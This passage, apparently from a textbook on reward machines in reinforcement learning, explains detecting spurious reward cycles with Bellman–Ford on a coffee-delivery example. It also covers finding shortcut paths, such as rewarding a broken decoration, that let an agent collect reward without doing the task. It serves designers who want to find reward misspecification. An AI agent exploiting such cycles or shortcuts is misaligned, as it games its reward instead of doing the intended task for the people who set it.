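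With negative rewards, a paid transition inside a component is only a warning, because penalties elsewhere on the cycle may outweigh it. The Bellman–Ford algorithm can settle the matter. It gives every state a value of 0 and then repeatedly raises each state's value to the best total it can get by arriving from another state:

D(v) ← the larger of D(v) and the highest D(u) + ρ(u, e) over all transitions from u to v.

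If a machine has no reward cycle, repeating a cycle never increases the total reward, so the best path visits each state at most once. In a machine with n states, such a path has at most n − 1 transitions, so the values stop changing after n − 1 rounds. If a value still rises in round n, the machine contains a reward cycle.

Suppose the two-state coffee machine gives a penalty of 0.3 for every coffee pickup, and a second pickup leaves it in "has coffee". After the first round, "no coffee" has a value of 1 and "has coffee" a value of 0. In the second round, the value of "has coffee" rises to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which reveals the cycle. If the penalty is 1.5, no value changes in the second round, so the machine has no reward cycle.

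The search covers only the machine, so it may report a cycle that the environment makes impossible or that is not worth an agent's time. A designer who has a model of the environment can run the same search on the product of the environment and the machine. For the 9 × 12 office grid and a two-state machine, this product is a very small graph, with at most 216 pairs, or 432 if the office has only one cup of coffee and the environment state records whether it is still available.

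### Why the search cannot recognise a mistake

A program that examines only a machine's states, transitions and rewards cannot determine whether a reward cycle is spurious, because that depends on the true task. The same two-state machine is wrong for the coffee task and correct for the task with repeated requests, so the program must give the same answer for both.

The search can therefore only produce questions, such as "Does getting coffee and going to the office a second time earn another reward?" The designer can answer them from knowledge of the task, or the agent can test them if the environment still gives the true rewards. If the machine was inferred from old records and nobody knows the task well enough, the questions remain unanswered.

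Asking the designer one question for each rewarded transition may not be enough. Suppose the task is to repeatedly wait for a request, fetch coffee and deliver it. If the algorithm wrongly merges the states before and after the request, the machine has a legitimate reward cycle that includes the request and a spurious one that skips it, and both share the same rewarded delivery. A designer who sees only the legitimate cycle will approve the machine.

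Shortcuts need a separate search, because a machine can have one without having any reward cycle. A designer could list the paths from the initial state to each rewarded transition and check whether the events on each path should be rewarded. For the machine that ignores coffee, the list shows that visiting the office alone is rewarded, which is an obvious mistake. For the machine that merges "has coffee" with "decoration broken", the two shortest paths are equally long: getting coffee and then going to the office, and breaking a decoration and then going to the office. A program that printed only the coffee path would miss the shortcut, so the designer needs to see every path that does not repeat a state. In a large machine, there may be far too many such paths for a person to read.
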